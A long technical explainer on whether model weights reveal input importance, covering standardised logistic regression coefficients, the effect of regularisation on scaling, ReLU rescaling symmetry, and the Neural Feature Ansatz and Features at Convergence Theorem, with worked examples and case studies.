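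*Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) reports a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on their height. The slope is 0.024 if height is in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1549 in miles. *Computing standardized logistic regression coefficients* (2016), a discussion from the drug-repurposing project Rephetio, quotes the statistician Alan Agresti's textbook rule that comparing raw weights is meaningful only between yes/no inputs, or between numeric inputs with the same units.

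Dividing the raw weights (0.6 / 0.05 = 12) shows that switching the yes/no input from no to yes moves the logit as much as a 12-year difference in age. This holds whether age is measured in years or months, since 12 years is 144 months. To rank the two inputs, someone has to decide how many years make a typical difference in age.

### Standardised weights and Gelman's rule

The usual answer is one standard deviation, the most common measure of how widely an input varies around its average. The standardised weight is the raw weight times the input's standard deviation $s_i$:

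$$\beta_i = w_i\, s_i$$

If the standard deviation of age is 15 years, its standardised weight is 0.05 × 15 = 0.75. Measuring age in months makes the weight 12 times smaller and the standard deviation 12 times larger, so the standardised weight stays the same. A yes/no input that is "yes" in a share $q$ of cases has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 when $q = 0.5$. Its standardised weight is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so age now has the larger weight.

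However, a weight for half a step from no to yes is hard to interpret. Williams (2022) objects in *Standardized Coefficients in Logistic Regression* that a one-standard-deviation increase in a variable like gender makes no sense. Many analysts therefore standardise only the numeric inputs and leave the yes/no inputs as they are. The weights are then mismatched, because switching a balanced yes/no input from no to yes is a change of two standard deviations, while the weight for age reflects a change of only one. Gelman corrects this by dividing numeric inputs by two standard deviations. The weight for age then compares someone one standard deviation above the average with someone one below it, a gap of 30 years in this example.

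| Scale | Age | Yes/no input |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, age in years | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Raw, age in centuries | 5.00 | 0.60 |
| Both per standard deviation | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Only age per standard deviation | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Gelman's rule | 1.50 | 0.60 |

Under Gelman's rule, the 30-year gap multiplies the odds by about 4.5, and the switch from no to yes multiplies them by about 1.8. The ratio of the two weights is still 2.5, the same as when both are per standard deviation, but each weight now corresponds to a difference that can occur between two real people.

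Rescaling also changes rankings in real data. Gelman fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether a New York apartment has rodents. On the raw scale, the count of defects in the apartment has a weight of 0.49, slightly smaller in size than the weights for Hispanic residents (0.51) and white residents (−0.56). After rescaling, defects have by far the largest weight, 1.47. Williams presents a regression of body mass on four inputs for 10,337 people. The raw weights for two yes/no inputs, being Black and being female, are larger in size than those for height and age. Per standard deviation, height and age rank first. The order doesn't always change. In Williams's model of which of 32 students get an A, grade point average has a larger weight than a test score both before and after rescaling, but the ratio between them falls from 30 to 3.6.

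Dividing a weight by its standard error also removes the units, a method Rephetio traces to Goodman. But the result measures how strong the evidence is that the weight differs from zero, so a tiny effect can score highly if there are enough cases.

### What standardising leaves unsolved

A standard deviation depends on the cases used to calculate it. If a university clinic uses the same model on patients whose ages have a standard deviation of 5 years, the standardised weight for age falls to 0.25, below the 0.30 of the yes/no input, even though the model is unchanged. Gelman credits this objection to King (1986), and Williams warns that the same problem undermines comparisons between groups, since an input might be divided by 10 in one group and by 7 in another. A standardised ranking therefore needs to be reported with the population it applies to. Part of the appeal of reading weights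 is that it requires no data, and standardising loses this advantage.

Rare inputs are harder to compare. Suppose 1% of patients have a certain diagnosis and its weight is 3. Its standard deviation is about 0.1, so its standardised weight is 0.30, the same as that of the balanced input with a weight of 0.6. Yet for patients who have the diagnosis, it multiplies the odds by 20. Whether the two inputs are equally important depends on whether we are asking about the whole population or about those patients. Gelman's rule leaves the rare input at 3, which puts it ahead of age. Gelman concedes that a full comparison of yes with no may overstate the importance of a rare condition, and that neither scaling by one standard deviation nor scaling by two solves every problem of interpretation.

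Numeric inputs with a long tail cause a similar problem. Take 99 values with a standard deviation of 1 and add one value 100 units from their average. The standard deviation rises to about 10. If the raw weight stays the same, the standardised weight also rises about tenfold. For inputs with outliers, *Neural Network FAQ, part 2 of 7* (Sarle, 1997) recommends measures of spread that a few extreme values can't distort. Another option on Gelman's list is to compare two points, such as the 25th and 75th percentiles of income, although the analyst has to choose them.

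The zero point also matters when a model multiplies inputs together. Gelman's regression of party identification on survey answers includes the product of income and political ideology. The raw weight for income is −0.43, which is its effect for someone with an ideology score of 0, a score outside the 1-to-7 scale. After Gelman subtracts the averages and rescales, the weight is +0.41, which is the effect for someone of average ideology. For this reason, Gelman refits the model on the rescaled inputs instead of just multiplying the old weights.

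Correlated inputs raise an objection that Gelman takes from Bring (1994). A weight describes a change in one input while the others stay fixed, but the standard deviation describes how much the input varies when the others vary too. If age and years since leaving school have a correlation of 0.95, then among people of the same age the second input has less than a third of its overall standard deviation. A full standard deviation is not a typical change for them. (Correlation also affects the fitted weights themselves.)

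### Penalties make the model depend on the units

So far, changing the units has changed only how the model is described. An ordinary logistic regression gives the same standardised weights whether the analyst standardises the inputs before fitting or multiplies each weight by its input's standard deviation afterwards. This is no longer true when training penalises large weights, as weight decay does.

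Weight decay in its basic form adds the sum of the squared weights, times a constant, to the error that training minimises. A weight of 0.05 per year of age adds 0.0025 to that sum. If age is measured in centuries, the same effect requires a weight of 5, which adds 25. Weight decay therefore shrinks the effect of age far more when age is in centuries, and this changes the model's predictions.

Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, work out what happens to yes/no inputs. For linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, no noise, $n$ cases and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on squared weights, an unscaled yes/no input keeps this fraction of its true weight:

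$$\frac{n\,q(1-q)}{n\,q(1-q) + \lambda}$$

With 1,000 cases and $\lambda = 100$, a balanced input keeps 71% of its weight, and an input that is "yes" in 1% of cases keeps 9%. Two inputs with the same true effect would look very different in a chart of the weights. If the analyst divides each input by its standard deviation before fitting, $q$ drops out, and both keep $n/(n+\lambda)$, or 91%. However, this makes estimates for rare inputs noisier.

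The right correction depends on the penalty. The lasso, which penalises absolute weights and sets some of them to exactly zero, requires dividing each yes/no input by its variance, $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the proportion of cases in which the input is 1. Larsson and Wallin simulated 500 cases with 1,000 yes/no inputs, 20 of which had a true weight of 1. Without scaling, the lasso consistently gave a weight of zero to the most lopsided of the 20, which had the value 1 in 99% of cases. For the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, no such rescaling removes the dependence on $q$, and removing it requires separate penalty strengths for each input.

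The choice also affects how yes/no inputs compare with numeric ones. If the analyst standardises the numeric inputs and leaves a balanced yes/no input as 0 and 1, the lasso treats a switch from no to yes as comparable to four standard deviations of a numeric input. Under Gelman's rule, the switch would be comparable to two.

Scaling the inputs differently before fitting can greatly change the weights in real data. Larsson and Wallin fitted the lasso to the triazines dataset twice, once after standardising the inputs and once after dividing each input by its largest absolute value. They then converted the weights back to the original units. The five largest weights from the first fit were all zero in the second. Rescaling the weights cannot reconcile the two rankings, because they come from different models.

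Software may report weights on a different scale from the one the penalty used. By default, the R package glmnet standardises the inputs, fits the model and then converts the weights back to the original units. Rephetio explains that the user has to multiply each reported weight by its input's standard deviation to recover the weight that the penalty acted on.

### The first layer of a network

The same rule applies to a weight matrix, one column at a time. Write each input as its mean plus a number of standard deviations, $x_i = m_i + s_i z_i$. The sum in hidden unit $k$ becomes

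$$b_k + \sum_i W_{ki}\,x_i \;=\; \Big(b_k + \sum_i W_{ki}\,m_i\Big) + \sum_i (W_{ki}\,s_i)\,z_i$$

Subtracting the means changes only the biases, and dividing by the standard deviations multiplies each column $i$ of $W$ by $s_i$. This also multiplies input $i$'s column norm and connection-weight score by $s_i$. For the Garson score, the weights have to be multiplied by $s_i$ before they are divided by each hidden unit's total, because that total adds up weights with different measurement units.

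In the three-input network used earlier to compare the formulas, changing the units of one input changes the ranking. Suppose input 1 is in years and we convert it to months, dividing its weights by 12 so that the network's output stays the same in every case. Its column shrinks from (2, 1) to (0.17, 0.08) and its norm from 2.24 to 0.19, which moves it from first place to last. The Garson scores for inputs 1, 2 and 3, in the version where the output weights cancel, go from 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 to 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The scores of inputs 2 and 3 change even though only input 1 was rescaled.

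A standardised first-layer weight is also less informative than a standardised coefficient in logistic regression. It gives the exact change in a hidden unit's sum when the input rises by one standard deviation, but the effect on the logit depends on the rest of the network, and a change that large can switch units on or off.

Sarle notes that, in theory, a network like this rarely needs standardised inputs, because the first layer's weights and biases can undo any rescaling. But training may not find those weights, since it usually starts from small random weights of about the same size for every input. With a starting weight of 0.01, an income of \$50,000 contributes 500 to a hidden unit's sum and an age of 40 contributes 0.4. Sarle recommends centring the inputs near zero, with most values between about −1 and 1 or −2 and 2, partly because many hidden units otherwise start with boundaries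 that miss the data altogether. Weight decay also makes the trained network depend on the inputs' scale. So training on age in months instead of years generally produces a different network, not the same one with its age weights divided by 12.

Comparing the columns of $W$ therefore requires knowing how the inputs were scaled in training. If every input had a standard deviation of 1, the columns can be compared directly. Otherwise, each column first has to be multiplied by the standard deviation of its input.

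### Seven uncertainty inputs in a heart-disease classifier

*GRC-ProbNet* (Shah, Todd et al., 2026) presents a classifier that separates healthy from diseased hearts in CT scans. Five copies of a segmentation model outline the parts of the heart in each scan. The classifier then receives 770 measurements of seven heart structures, such as volume, sphericity, texture and how far each structure deviates from a healthy template. Some versions add seven inputs that measure how uncertain each structure's outline is.

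Shah and colleagues compared the sizes of first-layer weights to find out whether the classifier used the uncertainty inputs. The mean size was 0.0929 for the seven uncertainty inputs and 0.0683 for all inputs. They concluded that the uncertainty inputs contribute "genuine downstream signal rather than mere noise".

The paper doesn't state how the inputs were scaled. Neither does *Cardiovascular disease classification using radiomics and geometric features from cardiac CT* (Mittal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which describes the predecessor, with the same kinds of measurements and the same type of classifier. The scaling could account for the whole difference in weights. An uncertainty score based on average entropy can't exceed about 2, whereas the volume of a heart chamber in cubic millimetres runs to tens of thousands. If the inputs weren't rescaled, one with small values needs a larger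 weight to have the same effect. The code is public, so readers can check how the inputs were scaled.

If the inputs were standardised, the comparison would show that the uncertainty inputs had somewhat larger incoming weights than average, with 1.2% of the total weight for 0.9% of the inputs. That would still be weak evidence that the classifier uses them. The classifier could have up to 12 hidden layers, and the comparison covers only the weights into the first. Useless inputs also have positive absolute weights, so an average above zero means little by itself. Many of the other 770 measurements probably overlap, and overlapping inputs can share their weight, which would lower the overall average. A better test would be to add seven inputs of pure noise, retrain, and compare their weights with those of the uncertainty inputs.

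The more direct evidence in the paper is what happened to accuracy when Shah and colleagues added the inputs. They report the AUROC, the chance that a diseased scan gets a higher score than a healthy one. It was 91.25% without uncertainty inputs, 92.71% with the seven entropy inputs and 92.92% with seven inputs based on disagreement between the five segmentation models. A third set of seven lowered it to 89.38%. (The phrase "entropy-derived features" suggests that the published weights come from the entropy version, but the paper doesn't say so outright.)

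The dataset had only 40 scans, 20 of each class. Each test group in the five-fold cross-validation had four diseased and four healthy scans, which gives 16 diseased-healthy pairs to rank. The 15 runs give 240 pairs in total, and the best version's gain amounts to four of them. The runs reuse the same 40 scans, and the network's settings were tuned separately for each set of inputs. Neither the weights nor the accuracy is enough to tell whether the uncertainty inputs help.

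### A classifier of Turing machines

*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger comparison. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that follows a table of rules. The paper examines 38,019 small ones that all accept a string of symbols if it contains an A or a 0. In some of these machines, accepted and rejected strings never pass through the same intermediate states, while in the others they share some.

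For each machine, Snikkers and colleagues calculated a table of 420 numbers, with rows for 28 test strings and columns for 15 rules. Each number describes roughly how the error caused by disturbing one rule changes when one string becomes more common. They then trained a linear support vector machine to use these numbers to distinguish the two kinds of machine. Like logistic regression, this classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs. It classified all 38,019 machines correctly when tested on machines left out of training. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 50%.

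The rows for rejected strings make up 21% of the table and hold 43% of the squared weight. Most of that weight is in a smaller block, the responses of rules for intermediate states to rejected strings, which has 37% of the squared weight on 14% of the entries. The remaining rows for rejected strings have about 6% of the squared weight on 7% of the entries, slightly less than an even share, so the concentration is specific to that block.

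This comparison avoids most of the difficulties with GRC-ProbNet. The classifier has no hidden layer, so its weights and bias are the whole model. Refitting it on different parts of the data gave nearly the same weights. A proof by Snikkers and colleagues also gives a reason, independent of the weights, to expect this block to matter. If a machine keeps rejected strings out of all the intermediate states, every column in the block must be a combination of the same two columns.

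Even here the scaling is incomplete, because Snikkers and colleagues standardised each column within each machine, across the 28 strings, but did not standardise each of the 420 entries across the 38,019 machines. The first step removes an unknown constant that would otherwise multiply the column, but comparing the classifier's weights requires the second. An entry that hardly varies from machine to machine could have a large weight and still do little to separate the machines. Multiplying each weight by its entry's standard deviation across the machines would correct for this. Until someone does that, the 37% shows where the classifier is most sensitive per unit of input, but it remains unknown how much the block helps to tell real machines apart.

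## What the mathematics says about weights and gradients

Standardising the inputs removes one arbitrary scale from a weight matrix, but every hidden unit in a ReLU network also has its own scale, which doesn't affect the predictions. This proves that the column norm can't measure what an arbitrary network does. Trained networks aren't arbitrary, though, and since 2022 researchers have published several papers looking for an equation that links their weights to their gradients.

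### Rescaling a hidden unit

Multiplying the sum in a ReLU unit by a positive number $c$ multiplies the unit's output by $c$ as well. Dividing the output weight by $c$ then restores the original logit:

$$\frac{v_k}{c}\,\max\Big(0,\; c\,b_k + \sum_i c\,W_{ki}\,x_i\Big) \;=\; v_k\,\max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_i W_{ki}\,x_i\Big)$$

If you multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the network's output stays the same for every input. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves this for any hidden unit in a fully connected network of any depth, and *Path-conditioned training* (2026) calls it neuron-wise rescaling symmetry. S-shaped activation functions don't have this property because they flatten out for large sums.

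In the three-input network used earlier to compare the formulas, rescaling the second unit by a factor of 10 changes its incoming weights from (1, −1, 1) to (10, −10, 10) and its output weight from −2 to −0.2. The scores for inputs 1, 2 and 3 are then as follows.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Column norm | 2.24, 1.41, 1.00 | 10.20, 10.05, 10.00 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 3, 2, 1 | 12, 11, 10 |
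| Garson, output weights cancel | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |
| Garson, shares times output weight | 0.44, 0.33, 0.22 | 0.61, 0.33, 0.06 |
| Absolute products, scaled at the end | 0.44, 0.33, 0.22 | 0.44, 0.33, 0.22 |
| Connection weights | 0, 3, −2 | 0, 3, −2 |

The column norms are now almost equal, although the network makes the same predictions as before. Connection-weight scores don't change, because they use only the products $v_k W_{ki}$, in which the factor cancels. The Garson score without output weights doesn't change either, because it uses only each input's share of a unit's incoming weights. The Garson version that multiplies those shares by the output weight does change, because rescaling alters the output weight but not the shares.

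Rescaling preserves the order of the column norms here only because, in both units, input 1's absolute weight is at least as large as input 2's, and input 2's is at least as large as input 3's. When each of two inputs has the larger absolute weight in at least one unit, rescaling can give either input the larger norm. For example, if the rows of $W$ are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the two columns have equal norms. Multiplying the second row by 10 makes the norms 10.2 and 20.0, and multiplying the first row by 10 instead makes them 20.0 and 10.2. Someone who wanted an input to look unimportant could often shrink its column norm this way without changing any predictions.

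Any score meant to describe the network's behaviour must stay the same under rescaling, but a score can meet this requirement and still be wrong. The cancelling Garson score and connection weights both meet it but give conflicting results for input 1.

Weights can also differ in ways that no rescaling explains. For example, a network can have four ReLU units with incoming weights (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and output weights ½, −½, ½ and −½. The first two units contribute half of $x_1 + x_2$ and the other two contribute half of $x_1 - x_2$, so the logit is exactly $x_1$. Input 2 never affects the logit, yet both columns of the incoming weight matrix have a norm of 2 and each input gets half of the Garson score. The connection-weight score of input 2 is correctly zero. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) makes the same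 point for targets that depend on a single direction in the input. All networks that fit such a target exactly have the same average gradients, including networks whose hidden units don't line up with that direction.

### How training sets the scale

A person editing the weight file can choose the factor $c$ freely, but training constrains its value. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling changes how fast a unit's incoming and outgoing weights learn. In the rescaled three-input network, the second unit's incoming weights are ten times as large as before and their gradients are a tenth as large, so they change 100 times more slowly relative to their size. The output weight changes 100 times faster relative to its size.

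Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 1.01 has the same effect on the logit as multiplying its output weight by 1.01. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the squared length of the incoming weights and the square of the output weight therefore change at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant. *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Nyström, 2026) lists this among the known results for ReLU-type networks without biases. If all the weights start close to zero, the difference stays close to zero, and every unit ends up with an output weight about as large in magnitude as the length of its incoming weights.

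Weight decay leads to the same balance from any starting point, because it favours the version with the smallest sum of squared weights. For the three-input network this sum is 13, and after the rescaling it is 306. The smallest sum that rescaling can reach is 11.4, when both units are balanced. In a balanced network, the column norm satisfies

$$N_i^2 = \sum_k |v_k|\,\frac{W_{ki}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_j W_{kj}^2}}$$

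The right-hand side is the same for every rescaled version of the network, so it can be computed from any version's weights. The three-input network has balanced norms of 1.72, 1.27 and 1.07. The formula also includes the output weights, so the objection that column norms ignore later layers is weaker for balanced networks.

Weight decay also discourages roundabout solutions. The four-unit network that computes $x_1$ has a sum of squared weights of 5.7 once it is balanced. A simpler network, with two units that compute $\max(0, x_1)$ and $\max(0, -x_1)$, has a sum of only 4, and its column for input 2 is zero. Balance gives no information about which units are switched on in real cases or whether their effects cancel. Finding that out would require relating the weights to the gradients on the data.

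### The Neural Feature Ansatz

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed an ansatz (an educated guess at the form of an answer) relating weights and gradients. It connects two square tables, each with one row and one column per input.

The neural feature matrix is $W^\top W$. Its diagonal holds the squared column norms, and the entry for inputs $i$ and $j$ is the sum of $W_{ki}W_{kj}$ over the hidden units. For the three-input network it is

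$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The average gradient outer product multiplies the gradient by its own transpose in each case and averages over the $N$ cases:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla f(x^{(n)})\,\nabla f(x^{(n)})^\top$$

The diagonal of the average gradient outer product holds the mean squared gradient of the output with respect to each input. *K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) describes this value as the input's importance, and it is the square of the root-mean-square sensitivity that the NeuralSens package reports. Each off-diagonal entry shows whether the output tends to respond to two inputs in the same cases and in the same direction.

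The Neural Feature Ansatz states that, in a trained network, the first matrix is proportional to a power of the second:

$$W^\top W \;\propto\; G^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

Raising a matrix like $G$ to a power keeps its eigenvectors (the directions it only stretches) and raises the amount of stretch along each one to that power. The 2022 paper used a power of 1, and later work allows others. The ansatz also covers deeper layers, with the gradient taken with respect to the layer's own inputs. If the ansatz held exactly with a power of 1, ranking the inputs by column norm would give the same order as ranking them by average sensitivity, without requiring the data.

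Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this on 121 tabular classification tasks and on images. For each task, they trained a network with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and computed the correlation between the entries of the two matrices. The median correlation was above 0.85. When they used the Adam optimiser, layers of 64 units and four other nonlinear functions, it was above 0.65 in every layer. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues also found a high correlation in networks trained on modular arithmetic (*Emergence in non-neural models*, 2024).

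Two choices in the tabular test make the agreement better than a user could expect from an ordinary weight file. Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the first-layer weights very close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0001, and subtracted these starting weights before computing the neural feature matrix, so they compared the gradients with what training had added. In other experiments, they varied the standard deviation from 0.1 down to 0.00000001 and found that smaller starting weights gave higher correlations.

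By default, the PyTorch library draws each starting weight between $-1/\sqrt{d}$ and $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 29 inputs, about the average for the 121 tasks, and 64 hidden units, every column starts with a norm of about 0.86. Without weight decay, the column for an input that training never used would keep that norm. With the near-zero start and 1,024 units, that column would have a norm of about 0.003.

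The correlation also says less about rankings than it seems to. With 29 inputs, each matrix has 841 entries, and only 29 of them are on the diagonal. In the three-input network, input 1 has the largest column norm but the smallest root-mean-square gradient in the earlier population where half of the cases switch on both units and a quarter switch on each unit alone. Even there, the correlation between the two matrices is 0.66. (Nobody trained this network, so it is no counterexample to the ansatz.)

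### Why the ansatz might hold

The simplest case is a network trained on a single example $x$. Each training step adds a multiple of $x$ to the weights of every hidden unit. If the weights start at zero, every row of $W$ remains a multiple of $x$, and so does the gradient with respect to the input, because it is a weighted sum of the rows. $W^\top W$ and the outer product of the gradient with itself are therefore both proportional to $x x^\top$. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove this for training that updates only the first layer. Nonzero starting weights leave a remainder unrelated to the task, so the researchers subtracted those weights.

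With many training cases, the gradients differ from case to case, so the proof no longer works. Another of their theorems covers deep ReLU networks of unlimited width whose later layers have random weights. The idea can be shown with one hidden layer. If the output weights are random, with mean zero and equal variance, the products of different units' output weights average to zero. If each unit is also on in half of the cases, the average of $G$ is proportional to $W^\top W$. Column norms would thus be a good guide if the output weights were unrelated to the incoming weights and every unit were on equally often, but training guarantees neither condition.

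In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole and Mitliagkas (2024) show that the correlation is equivalent to an alignment between the structure of the weight matrix and quantities that determine how the hidden units' sums change during training. They prove that a form of this alignment occurs almost surely in certain high-dimensional settings.

### The proof for networks without nonlinear functions

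Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved an exact version of the ansatz for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. The proof is short for a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = v^\top W x$.

1. The gradient is $W^\top v$ in every case, so $G = W^\top v\,v^\top W$.
2. Suppose the two layers are balanced, which here means $W W^\top = v\,v^\top$.
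3. Replacing $v\,v^\top$ by $W W^\top$ gives $G = W^\top W\,W^\top W = (W^\top W)^2$.

The neural feature matrix is therefore the square root of $G$. Each additional layer allows one more replacement and adds one more factor, so for a network with $L$ weight matrices, counting the output weights as one,

$$W_1^\top W_1 = G^{1/L}$$

The exponent itself was already known. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, credit it to Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024), in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*.

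For a binary classifier with a single logit, the exponent has no effect on the ranking. A deep linear network is a logistic regression with coefficients $\beta$, and in the balanced case every column norm is proportional to $|\beta_i|$. For example, with one hidden layer and $\beta = (3, 4)$, the diagonal of $G$ is 9 and 16, and the diagonal of its square root is 1.8 and 3.2. The column norms are 1.34 and 1.79, which are in the ratio 3 to 4. This is the best result for reading the first layer, but it applies to a model whose user could just compute $\beta$.

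These results depend on the layers being balanced. Gradient flow preserves whatever balance or imbalance the layers start with. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the imbalance shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the training time (roughly the learning rate times the number of steps). With $\lambda = 0.01$, it halves about every 35 units of time. At a learning rate of 0.0001, which Tansley and colleagues used in some of their experiments, halving takes about 350,000 steps. The guaranteed rate at which the neural feature matrix approaches $G^{1/L}$ is slower, with the exponent divided by $L$. Deeper networks did align more slowly in their experiments.

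Those experiments used 20 inputs, linear layers of width 64 and one ReLU layer at the end. They compared the two matrices for the linear part by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional. With a balanced start, similarity was highest at the exponent $1/L$ regardless of weight decay. With PyTorch's default start, this happened only if weight decay was strong enough. In a five-layer example, the similarity rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterwards, so an untrained network can score above 0.9.

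It is less clear how far the result extends to nonlinear networks. Xiao, Sui and Ruan (2026), in *Flag Varieties*, also find that weight decay aligns neighbouring layers exponentially fast, but show that nonlinear functions generally prevent exact alignment.

### A counterexample with two inputs

Tansley and colleagues also give a small ReLU network for which the ansatz is false. It computes

$$f(x) = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$$

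with one hidden unit per input, all weights equal to 1 and no biases. The neural feature matrix is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The cases are spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1, so each combination of signs occurs a quarter of the time.

| Signs of $x_1$, $x_2$ | Gradient | Outer product |
|---|---|---|
| +, + | (1, 1) | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ |
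| +, − | (1, 0) | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| −, + | (0, 1) | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| −, − | (0, 0) | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ |

The average of the four outer products is

$$G = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) by 3/4 and the direction (1, −1) by 1/4. The identity matrix stretches both by the same amount. Since $(3/4)^\alpha$ is larger than $(1/4)^\alpha$ for every positive $\alpha$, no power of $G$ is proportional to the identity matrix. Rescaling the hidden units doesn't help either, because it changes only the diagonal of the neural feature matrix and the off-diagonal entries stay at zero. (The paper prints the condition for a unit being on as $x_i > 1$. It should be $x_i > 0$, which is what its result uses.)

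The counterexample refutes the ansatz as an exact law but has little effect on the ranking of inputs. Both matrices have equal diagonal entries, so both correctly give the two inputs equal importance. The matrices differ in how often the inputs matter together. The correlation used in the tabular test would not detect this difference, because the entries (1, 0, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1, 2) have a correlation of exactly 1.

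A change in the data can make the column norms and the mean squared gradients rank the inputs differently, as it did for the three-input network. If $x_1$ is positive in 90% of cases and $x_2$ in 10%, the column norms are still equal, but the mean squared gradients are 0.9 and 0.1.

Tansley and colleagues point out that a wider network can compute the same function and satisfy the ansatz. Adding a third hidden unit with incoming weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero changes the neural feature matrix to

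$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is proportional to $G$. The third unit has no influence on the output, so the agreement is an accident of idle weights. Weight decay would also remove it, because those weights add to the penalty without reducing the error. In linear networks weight decay brings about the ansatz, but here it would destroy it.

Nyström studies a weaker condition, that the two matrices have the same eigenvectors but may stretch them by different amounts. The two-unit counterexample meets this condition, since the identity matrix stretches every direction equally. But training does not always produce even this weaker condition. In Nyström's simulations, the error fell about a thousandfold, but one measure of the mismatch between the weights and the pattern of slopes in the hidden units did not fall. The agreement between weights and gradients varied by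 layer and often came from large effects that cancelled each other.

### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera and colleagues took a different approach. They asked which equation the weights must satisfy when training has finished, and derived it without any guess about how networks learn. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The network uses the matrix $W$ only to multiply the values coming into that layer.
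- Training includes weight decay, with a strength $\lambda$ greater than zero.
- Training has converged, in the sense that no small change in $W$ would reduce or increase the total of error and penalty to first order.

For the first layer, write $\ell_n$ for the error on case $n$. The theorem states that

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{N\lambda}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \ell_n}{\partial x}\; x^{(n)\top}$$

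To prove the theorem, let $g_n$ be the gradient of the error on case $n$ with respect to the hidden units' sums. At convergence, the gradients of the weight decay penalty and the average error cancel, so $\lambda W + \frac1N\sum_n g_n x^{(n)\top} = 0$. Multiplying from the left by $W^\top$ turns the first term into $\lambda W^\top W$ and, by the chain rule, turns each $g_n$ into the gradient of the error with respect to the inputs. Rearranging gives the theorem.

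A model with one weight and one training case illustrates the relation between weights and gradients. Let the model be $f = wx$, with $x = 1$, a target of 1, an error of $\frac12(1 - w)^2$ and weight decay $\lambda = 0.25$. Training converges to $w = 0.8$. The gradient of the error with respect to $x$ is then $-0.2 \times 0.8 = -0.16$, and multiplying it by $-1/\lambda = -4$ gives 0.64, which equals $w^2$.

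Applied to a binary classifier with the usual logistic error, the diagonal of the equation says what a column norm measures. With labels $y$ of 0 or 1 and predicted probabilities $p$,

$$N_i^2 = \frac{1}{N\lambda}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(y^{(n)} - p^{(n)}\big)\; x_i^{(n)}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x^{(n)})$$

The last two factors are gradient times input, an attribution method. At convergence, the squared column norm is therefore a sum of gradient-times-input scores over the training data. Each case counts in proportion to its remaining error, so cases that the network already classifies correctly with near certainty hardly count. A score counts positively if it pushes the logit towards the correct class. A column norm is thus closer to a contribution than to a sensitivity, but it describes the training cases, not the case that a user wants explained. It still depends on the inputs' units.

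Boix-Adsera and colleagues checked the theorem on five-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). At convergence, the two sides of their equation were generally more highly correlated than the two sides of the ansatz. The equation is proven to hold at convergence, so the high correlation mainly confirms that the networks had converged. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end. The theorem therefore doesn't justify reading the weights of a network whose training stopped early.

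The two equations performed about equally well as practical ways to weight inputs. Boix-Adsera and colleagues used each in a Recursive Feature Machine, a method without hidden layers that repeatedly fits a model, computes one of the matrices and uses it to reweight the inputs. Average accuracy on 120 tabular datasets was 85.22% with the theorem's matrix and 85.10% with the average gradient outer product, compared with 83.71% without reweighting. They also argue that for some models of this type the two matrices have the same structure and differ only in how they measure similarity between cases, which may explain why the ansatz so often seems to hold.

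Weights and gradients can favour opposite inputs. Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a task with four inputs and the target $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$. The inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0) in all but one in 100,000 cases, when they take random values of 0, 1 or 2. In the common case, changing $x_3$ or $x_4$ alone has no effect because the other is zero. Averaged over all cases, the squared gradient is about 24 times as large for $x_1$ and $x_2$ as for $x_3$ and $x_4$. The weights favour $x_3$ and $x_4$, because a network that also fits the rare cases needs much larger weights for the product $x_3x_4$.

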